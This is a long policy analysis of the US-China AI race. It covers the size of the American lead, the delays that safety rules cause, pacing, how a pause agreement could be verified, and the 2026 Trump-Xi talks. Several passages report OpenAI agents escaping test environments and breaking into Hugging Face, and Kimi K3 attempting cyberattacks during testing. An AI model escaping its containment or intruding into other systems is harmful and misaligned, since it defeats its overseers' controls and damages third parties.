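Estimates of the American lead in model performance range from a couple of weeks to most of a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models trailed on that index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar figures. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as an American model from the previous December. Its lag in cyber capabilities was only about four months.

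Other observers think the gap has almost gone. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 called it "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

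Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in percentages instead of months. On one high-school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Every strong model does well on easy tests, so the average gap can shrink towards zero while the models still differ widely on hard tasks. Developers also tend to rate their own models more favourably than outside testers do. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with current American models, while CAISI found it closer to one that was eight months old.

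Measuring the lead in months is also more useful here, because complying with a safety rule takes time. The most recent figure, from Raschka, put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind in December 2026. A lead of three to seven months seems a fair estimate for public models, though the lead in unreleased ones may be longer.

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at about nine to one. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years,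 which is clearly longer than the American lead in models.

### Can the United States keep it?

Abiri's explanation is diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to those behind. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and companies release models openly. Repeating an old result also quickly becomes cheaper. Matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. On a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power. Abiri concludes that a country that drops its safety rules accepts permanent risks for an advantage that lasts months.

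Anthropic replies that much of this diffusion is avoidable. It says Chinese laboratories stay close by using American chips they are not supposed to have, which they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. It says they also rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the US government closed both routes. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would gain from such a policy. But Reuters also found, in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, that Chinese organisations use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

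Events in November 2026 further supported Anthropic's view. American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, and on 19 November a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next large model. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

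It is too early to tell how far this will go. Z.ai has already released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that China also has dozens of strong developers. Trouble at two of them may therefore not hold back the rest.

If Anthropic is right, Abiri is too quick to treat the lead as bound to vanish. But that doesn't make safety rules a threat to it. In Anthropic's account, chip controls and protection against copying lengthen the lead, and a developer can have both while testing its models thoroughly. According to Astral Codex Ten, on projections for 2026, letting American companies sell advanced chips to China would have cut a computing advantage of between 10 and 30 times to about two, while the safety bills under discussion would have cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8.

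Some safety rules might even protect America's lead. Parrack argues that this lead is close to an illusion as long as China could steal the weights of the best American models, and that the laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing them. California's safety law SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights.

### Rules that cost days and rules that cost months

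The figure of 9.8 comes from a rough calculation about SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals. These ask the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million. Training a model of GPT-6's generation would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost. People at AI laboratories told the blog that delay, staff and added complexity would bring the total nearer to 1%. Outside audits and tracking devices on chips might add another 1%.

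This converts everything into money, but companies in a race worry more about time. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra provides a real example, taking 22 days from access to launch. In the worst case, American development would have stopped for those 22 days while Chinese developers continued at full speed. The table shows that delay and three longer ones as shares of a short and a long estimate of the lead.

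| Delay | Days | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra | 22 | 24% | 10% |
| Anthropic's postponed training run (at least six weeks) | 42 | 45% | 20% |
| A six-month pause | 183 | 197% | 86% |
| A review as long as the median for a new US medicine (9.9 months) | 301 | 324% | 141% |

The worst case greatly overstates how much testing would slow development. A company's researchers keep working on the next model while outsiders examine the current one, so testing may delay a launch without stopping development. Even if development stopped for 22 days before each of four launches a year, the company would lose 88 days a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last almost two and a half years, but a 93-day lead would last just over a year.

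The calculations also assume that Chinese developers make progress independently. If they learn partly from the answers of American models, a later American launch slows them too, and the leader loses less than the table suggests, though it is hard to say how much less.

Longer delays pose a greater risk to the US lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as its simplest option, that the government order a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Companies might have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. A six-month halt could use up most or all of the present lead if China did not halt too. A licensing requirement with no deadline for the regulator's decision could do the same.

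Abiri argues that well-designed rules need not slow anyone much, citing evidence mainly from other industries. Firms that tested new products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator reached the market 40% sooner than firms that went through ordinary authorisation. In the United States, the median review of a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. Neither case shows that rules would have little effect on the speed of AI development. The British comparison was only between regulated firms, and a 9.9-month review would take longer than the whole American lead in AI. The cases do suggest that a regulator with staff and a timetable works much faster than one without, which matters a great deal if Congress ever licenses frontier models.

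Chinese developers face rules too. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Abiri cites, found that this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Once the paperwork was standard, later models often cleared the process within weeks. However, the Chinese rules focus heavily on political content, and regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing before the rules took effect. The rules offer little assurance that China would match American tests for biological or cyber danger.

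Rules can also reduce demand for a country's AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that tests at a few rich laboratories are less of a concern than laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law slows the adoption of AI across the economy, and the blog expects China to compete hardest on adoption.

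Chinese open-weight models raise the same concern, because American companies can switch to them. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that businesses were adopting these models more slowly than closed American ones. Two months later, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one ranking of text models while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). An extra 1 or 2% on training costs would hardly affect a customer's choice when the price gap is that large, but a rule that kept new American models off the market for months might. Customers who switched would be using models with weaker safeguards, and a law on American developers wouldn't cover those models.

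### Whether the United States could afford to slow down

In an analysis published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Parrack considers pacing, one of the more demanding safety measures. Laboratories would slow their research, for instance under a cap on the computing power they use for it, but would keep selling and using their existing models. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and examines only its effect on American security.

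Parrack argues that America's nine-to-one advantage in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. With equally good models, the American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's speed on less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its counterpart, it would still pull ahead, but by the same square-root rule its research would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

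The second part of the argument is that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the armed forces. Suppose that China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run models, against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American laboratories each used half a unit for research, instead of just one, the ratio would still be 15.

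Pacing might also slow development less than it appears to, because accidents cause delays too. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have since set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Parrack raises three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies stayed apart. By the figures above, a leading American laboratory has only 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. China's total supply would therefore exceed the American laboratory's if the leading Chinese laboratory held less than about 29% of that total, which is quite possible because China has many developers. An American government that wanted to pace AI development safely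 might therefore need a way to combine its own laboratories' resources in an emergency.

Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. This seems the most serious of the three, because the whole case for slowing down depends on the size of the advantage in computing power. A nine-to-one advantage leaves a lot of room to slow down, but a two-to-one advantage leaves very little. A government that slowed its own developers while allowing large chip sales to China would be shrinking its lead in two ways at once.

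The United States might also lose its lead to China by accident. Estimates of the lead range from two weeks to eight months, so officials could easily slow AI development by more than they intended. They could reduce this risk by slowing down in small steps and testing each new Chinese model, as CAISI already does. But a laboratory could avoid these tests by keeping its best model secret, and if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, having nine times as many workers would do little to make up for having worse ones.

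### Whether speed brings more security than it costs

Abiri's last argument is that deregulation creates its own dangers. In the near term, it makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, models could give small groups the knowledge to make biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories used to have. In the long term, rivals may deploy systems that nobody can control. The incidents at OpenAI have made this last danger less hypothetical since Abiri wrote. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, and this harm did not require a foreign enemy.

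The best reply to Abiri's point about diffusion is that if capabilities spread within months, so do dangers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. An American law can stop an American company from releasing a model that helps to make a pathogen, but a foreign developer may publish an equally dangerous one soon afterwards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American institutes asked. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In some models of AI competition, the leader's domestic rules can raise global risk while a follower races.

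This reduces what American rules can achieve alone, but they still have some benefit. A few months' warning helps if defenders use it, as the makers of Firefox did. American companies also run the most capable systems, so they are the most likely source of a new kind of accident, and preventing one is a benefit whatever foreign developers do. The premise that slowing down harms security more than it helps therefore looks false for tests that take weeks, though it could be true for a long pause that only one side observes.

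The most convincing reason to hurry is that AI may soon speed up its own development. Anthropic expects this, and thinks that an advantage in computing power will then turn into a growing lead in algorithms. If so, a few weeks at the right moment could matter far more than they do today. But developers are also most likely to lose control of what they are building under these conditions. Anthropic does not conclude that rules should be dropped. It wants a long lead partly because a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues also predicts.

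### Whether the race is as described

The argument assumes that China is trying to reach the most powerful AI first. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, denied this and said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools and government. The national plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" programme both support his account. Astral Codex Ten describes the strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models, spends a decade developing its own chips, and tries to win by using AI sooner and more widely. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to accept such a plan.

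The evidence is mixed, but it fits a China that badly wants not to depend on the United States better than one racing to build superintelligence. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, and its armed forces buy commercial models. Some company leaders may also be more ambitious than the government, and Astral Codex Ten treats Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as an exception. Abiri concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes, because the deliberations are secret. A sudden American breakthrough could also change China's aims.

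If Chan is right that the main competition is over how widely each country uses AI, slowing frontier development would help China less than Vance and Cruz fear. Pacing as Parrack defines it would not affect that competition.

Some critics go further and say that talk of a race helps to start one. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that such talk was dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for rivals to talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Talk could start a race in the middle range of risk that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where the outcome depends on expectations. A senator who announces that America must outrace China gives Chinese officials a reason to expect a race, and their response then makes the senator seem right.

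Still, each government also watches what the other does. Chinese developers lost access to chips because of an American regulation, and American companies lost part of their lead to Chinese models. Softer language would not reverse either loss, but it might make officials more willing to believe that a rival's safety rule is only a safety rule. Abiri gives an example of how far they are from believing that now. When DeepSeek's success startled officials in Washington in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, praised President Trump for cancelling the previous administration's AI order, which Sacks complained had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". By then, China had required security assessments of its own public chatbots for well over a year.

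## Why rivals find it hard to agree on restraint

A government that doubts whether its rival would follow safety rules can propose that both adopt the same ones. Such a deal would leave both players in the prisoner's dilemma better off as long as it held. Yet rivals rarely agree to one, because either side can break it in secret, checking for violations costs money, and a country that lets inspectors in may reveal information that makes it less safe.

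### What inspectors would learn

If the United States and China promised to stop training stronger models, the promise would be worth little unless each side could discover a violation in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates what this might require with Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the two countries pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In the scenario, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited facilities.

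*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this kind of openness can threaten a country's security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure nobody is cheating, but what they see may also help their government plan an attack. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed the country.

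The problem may be worse for AI than for missiles, because anyone with full access to a model's weights can copy the model. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn fewer secrets, but they would also know less about how the chips were being used, since the same hardware can serve customers, make models more capable or support safety research. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis.

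Inspection also shows only what a country is doing now, while its rival worries about what it will do once it is stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks heavy today, such as a damaged reputation, might mean little to a country with overwhelming power. Leaders and their aims also change. Patell and Guest think rivals would be much easier to convince if they were unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, or whether the United States is close to having it. American promises would then only have to make rivals somewhat more confident, so that they don't start a war to stop the United States.

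### How long a pause could hold

In Gan's model of an agreement, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up quickly at first, then more slowly as less remains to copy, and draws level after 12 months.

A simpler version of the model, which assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, gives a formula for the catch-up time. It is the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the multiplier is 2, so the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

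The leader could use that year to pause alone. In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length cuts it only slightly more, to 27%, but two countries that pause together can do so for longer, and a 24-month joint pause cuts it to 7%. These results assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the dangerous period. If the follower's own development stays dangerous after that, the probability of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month joint pause.

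The longer a joint pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could catch up, because both countries keep adding chips while their AI systems stay the same. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. One that began after a year would need 8.61 months, and one that began after two years would need only 5.74, leaving the leader less than half as long to respond.

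Gan uses invented payoffs to work out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If the probability of discovery in time is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which equals the 2.5 from keeping to the pause when p is about 0.32. Monitoring that catches about one violation in three would therefore be enough to deter cheating, although a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

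Inspectors can reach that probability at low cost if they have a year to find the violation. With less time they have to look harder, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient monitoring to each country | Payoff after that cost (racing gives 1.00) |
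|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months and the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for the inspectors. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and by then the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. If a government needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. An agreement that also committed both countries to the same safety research, and verified that they did it, could last until month 25.5, because keeping to the pause would be safer and therefore worth more.

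Gan presents these dates as an illustration. Gan chose the values that the countries place on survival and on control without evidence to guide them, and also chose the cost of monitoring. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and a country that starts to cheat cannot stop. Overtaking the frozen leader counts as a decisive success, even though the leader would still finish first after restarting. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, so it leaves out the loss of security that concerned Coe and Vaynman.

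The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the rest of the model produces 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather do nothing than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

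The follower in the main example is also very weak. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's computing power, which would give it about a third of America's research speed. This puts China between two of Gan's other cases, in which cooperation ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not start an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper.

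On these figures, inspections alone seem unlikely to protect Plan A's pause for the full five years. But the response time shortens because computing power grows, and a treaty could limit that growth too, for example by restricting new data centres. Governments could also agree on a shorter pause, or on checks that become stricter each year.

### Domestic rules while a rival races

Without an agreement, a government can regulate only the companies under its own control. In Gan's model, some rules that would make the leader safer if it were alone raise the global risk when a follower is racing it. One is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the danger below a set level. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% without a follower, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% with one. Another rule makes laboratories do their research with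 models that are some months old. It lowers the probability from 75% to 68% without a follower, but raises the global probability from 80% to 87% with one.

Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower, which does less safety research, then catches up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period work better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power to make models stronger and 25% for safety throughout, the global probability falls to 41%.

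This is some of the best formal support for the claim that one country's safety rules can backfire, but it applies only to rules with particular timing and depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's development remains dangerous afterwards, the probability is 99% in a full-speed race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the rule on older models, so the rules achieve almost nothing but do no harm.

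### Two agreements that rivals kept

Governments have overcome similar obstacles before, but only for a time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, which it must have prepared for while the pause was still in force. Nobody had verified the pause, and it ended much as Gan's model would predict.

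Two years later the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could check compliance without entering each other's territory because radioactive debris drifts across borders, which is how an American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Underground tests were harder to check because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered two or three, so the treaty left out underground tests. As Coe and Vaynman would expect, the rivals banned only the tests they could check without revealing secrets.

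The countries that signed the treaty also gave up little, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and they did. American military chiefs supported it on condition that the country stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. That readiness served the same purpose as the threat to restart in Gan's model. China and France refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

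The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further and led nearly every country to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and they could develop substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits far greater than the costs even if it acted alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

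Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, countries reported their own production, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The violation took years to discover. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes over decades, but cheating on an AI agreement might have to be detected within months.

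AI has some of the conditions that made these agreements possible. Two countries dominate frontier development, a catastrophe would harm both, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a stronger model, so a ban on training would be hard to verify, like a ban on underground nuclear tests. AI also lacks a substitute like the ones that replaced CFCs, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally powerful system that is reliably safe.

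Public releases would be the easiest to check, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. A promise not to publish models that help with biological weapons would be far easier to verify than a limit on training. It would have the same gap as the test ban, since each country could still build such models in secret.

Chinese officials may not find the Cold War an encouraging precedent. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts its author's exchange with a counterpart in Beijing. When the author said that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

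### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrow agreement in Lima that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

The United States and China each set out their position before meeting again in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to discuss keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, and that American officials had suggested that laboratories police themselves to prevent cyberattacks.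 In a post, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions for talks. The United States would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and prove that any rules were equally effective against its own companies. CCTV also raised the possibility of jointly testing and regulating capabilities that could do serious harm.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's written list of results, with AI seventh. The countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House published almost the same text, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Neither text mentioned the pace of development,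 verification or limits on training.

Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had proposed five results. The September list contains two of these, an emergency line and a date for further discussion. The governments did not adopt the other three, which were to define a "genuine security threat", promise to publish safety research, and issue a joint statement about losing control of AI. Campbell (2026) had predicted roughly this outcome in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, with a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely and narrower cooperation possible.

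The presidents met again in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On 19 November Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new American restrictions appeared the same day, covering Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

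The main AI result, which Bessent announced on television the next day, was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

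Bessent's description of the promise leaves much open. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved in the decision. People outside an army could not easily find out whether a human took part at all. The promise also covers only the use of AI, so neither country has to train its models more slowly.

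An understanding can be useful even if it requires little of either side. If an escaped AI system broke into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident. The dialogue could also help each government understand what the other fears. But the agreements so far avoid the difficulties in Gan's model because they don't require either side to give up anything it would be tempted to keep.

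### Suspicion of containment and the use of pressure

Many Chinese commentators regard American proposals to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind. Qi (2026) collected such views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times in September after Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving. Ma expected no company to slow down, because each wanted only its rivals to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a story that capital tells to protect its interests. The Foreign Ministry was milder, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance.

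The article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe, because a state newspaper chooses whom to quote. But the suspicion has some basis. When Amodei appealed for a slower pace, he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. An official in Beijing could easily see this as a plan that would slow China much more than America. Ma's prediction now looks weaker, because Anthropic did delay training its next model.

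The Center for American Progress thinks China's condition about equal treatment is closer to being met than it sounds. In 2026 the US government restricted the release of American models but left Chinese open-weight models alone, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The think tank also argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to talk, because an uncontrolled American system could cause chaos that threatens the Communist Party's rule.

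In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", most obviously of the supply of advanced chips, to get a mutual deal. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), from March 2025, had already argued after DeepSeek's success that collaboration was the rational response to Chinese progress, and the later article adds a way to penalize refusal.

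Gan's model supports their premise about second place. In its main example, each country would win half of the control over AI in an open race, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If the leader would win 60%, cooperation ends at month 2.9, because the follower gains less from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. A credible threat could help by making the race less attractive to the follower. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out, although these were part of the treaty and applied to every country outside it.

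Pressure from one rival on another is riskier. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, warned that safety discussions could become another way to contain China, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). A threat to cut off chips would seem to confirm that warning. Thorbecke argues that governments should instead keep safety talks separate from the economic contest and first try to understand what the other side fears.

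The threat also works only if the United States would relent once China agreed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the United States in December 2026 as undecided between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for a pause, China would have more computing power during the pause, and the United States would have less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

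## Whether voters reward politicians for preventing harm

Governments have to win elections at home while they bargain with rivals abroad. Voters notice what prevention costs but not the disaster it averts. Elections can also discourage prevention because terms of office are short, credit is hard to assign, and voters may suspect that the harm was never likely.

### Why a disaster that never happens wins few votes

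Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years and presidents every four. If Congress passed a testing law in 2027 that stopped an attack in 2033, House members would have faced voters three times in between, and many would have left office.

Voters have trouble assigning credit for prevention even when the benefit comes quickly. If a terrorist fails to make a pathogen with an AI model's help, the credit may belong to the developer's filters, the outside evaluator who found a gap in them, or the company that refused to supply the DNA. A law may have made all of them more careful, but voters can't easily tell. Credit for disaster relief is much easier to assign, because a family that receives a cheque knows the government sent it.

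Voters may also doubt that there was anything to prevent. When precautions work, nothing happens, so they look unnecessary. The usual example of this "preparedness paradox" is the Year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

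The Y2K repairs probably prevented serious damage but also included a lot of waste, and nobody can say how much of each. Sceptics reasonably argued that Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. But much of those countries' software came from suppliers who had already fixed it for other customers, and some of the faults that people missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome.

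Even a rational voter would have learned little from that quiet New Year. People who believed in the danger expected the repairs to work, and people who doubted it expected nothing to happen anyway, so the uneventful night gave neither group a reason to change its mind. Voters will learn just as little if no attack ever follows OpenAI's repair of the biological safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

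The best-known test of how voters treat prevention is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared how Americans voted with federal disaster spending where they lived. The data cover the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For the three years before each election, the study added up each county's federal relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and its federal preparedness spending, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. The data also include damage from storms, floods, fires and other disasters.

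Some counties always lean towards one party, and some years are bad for whichever party holds the White House. The analysis adjusted for both, so it shows whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when spending there was unusually high.

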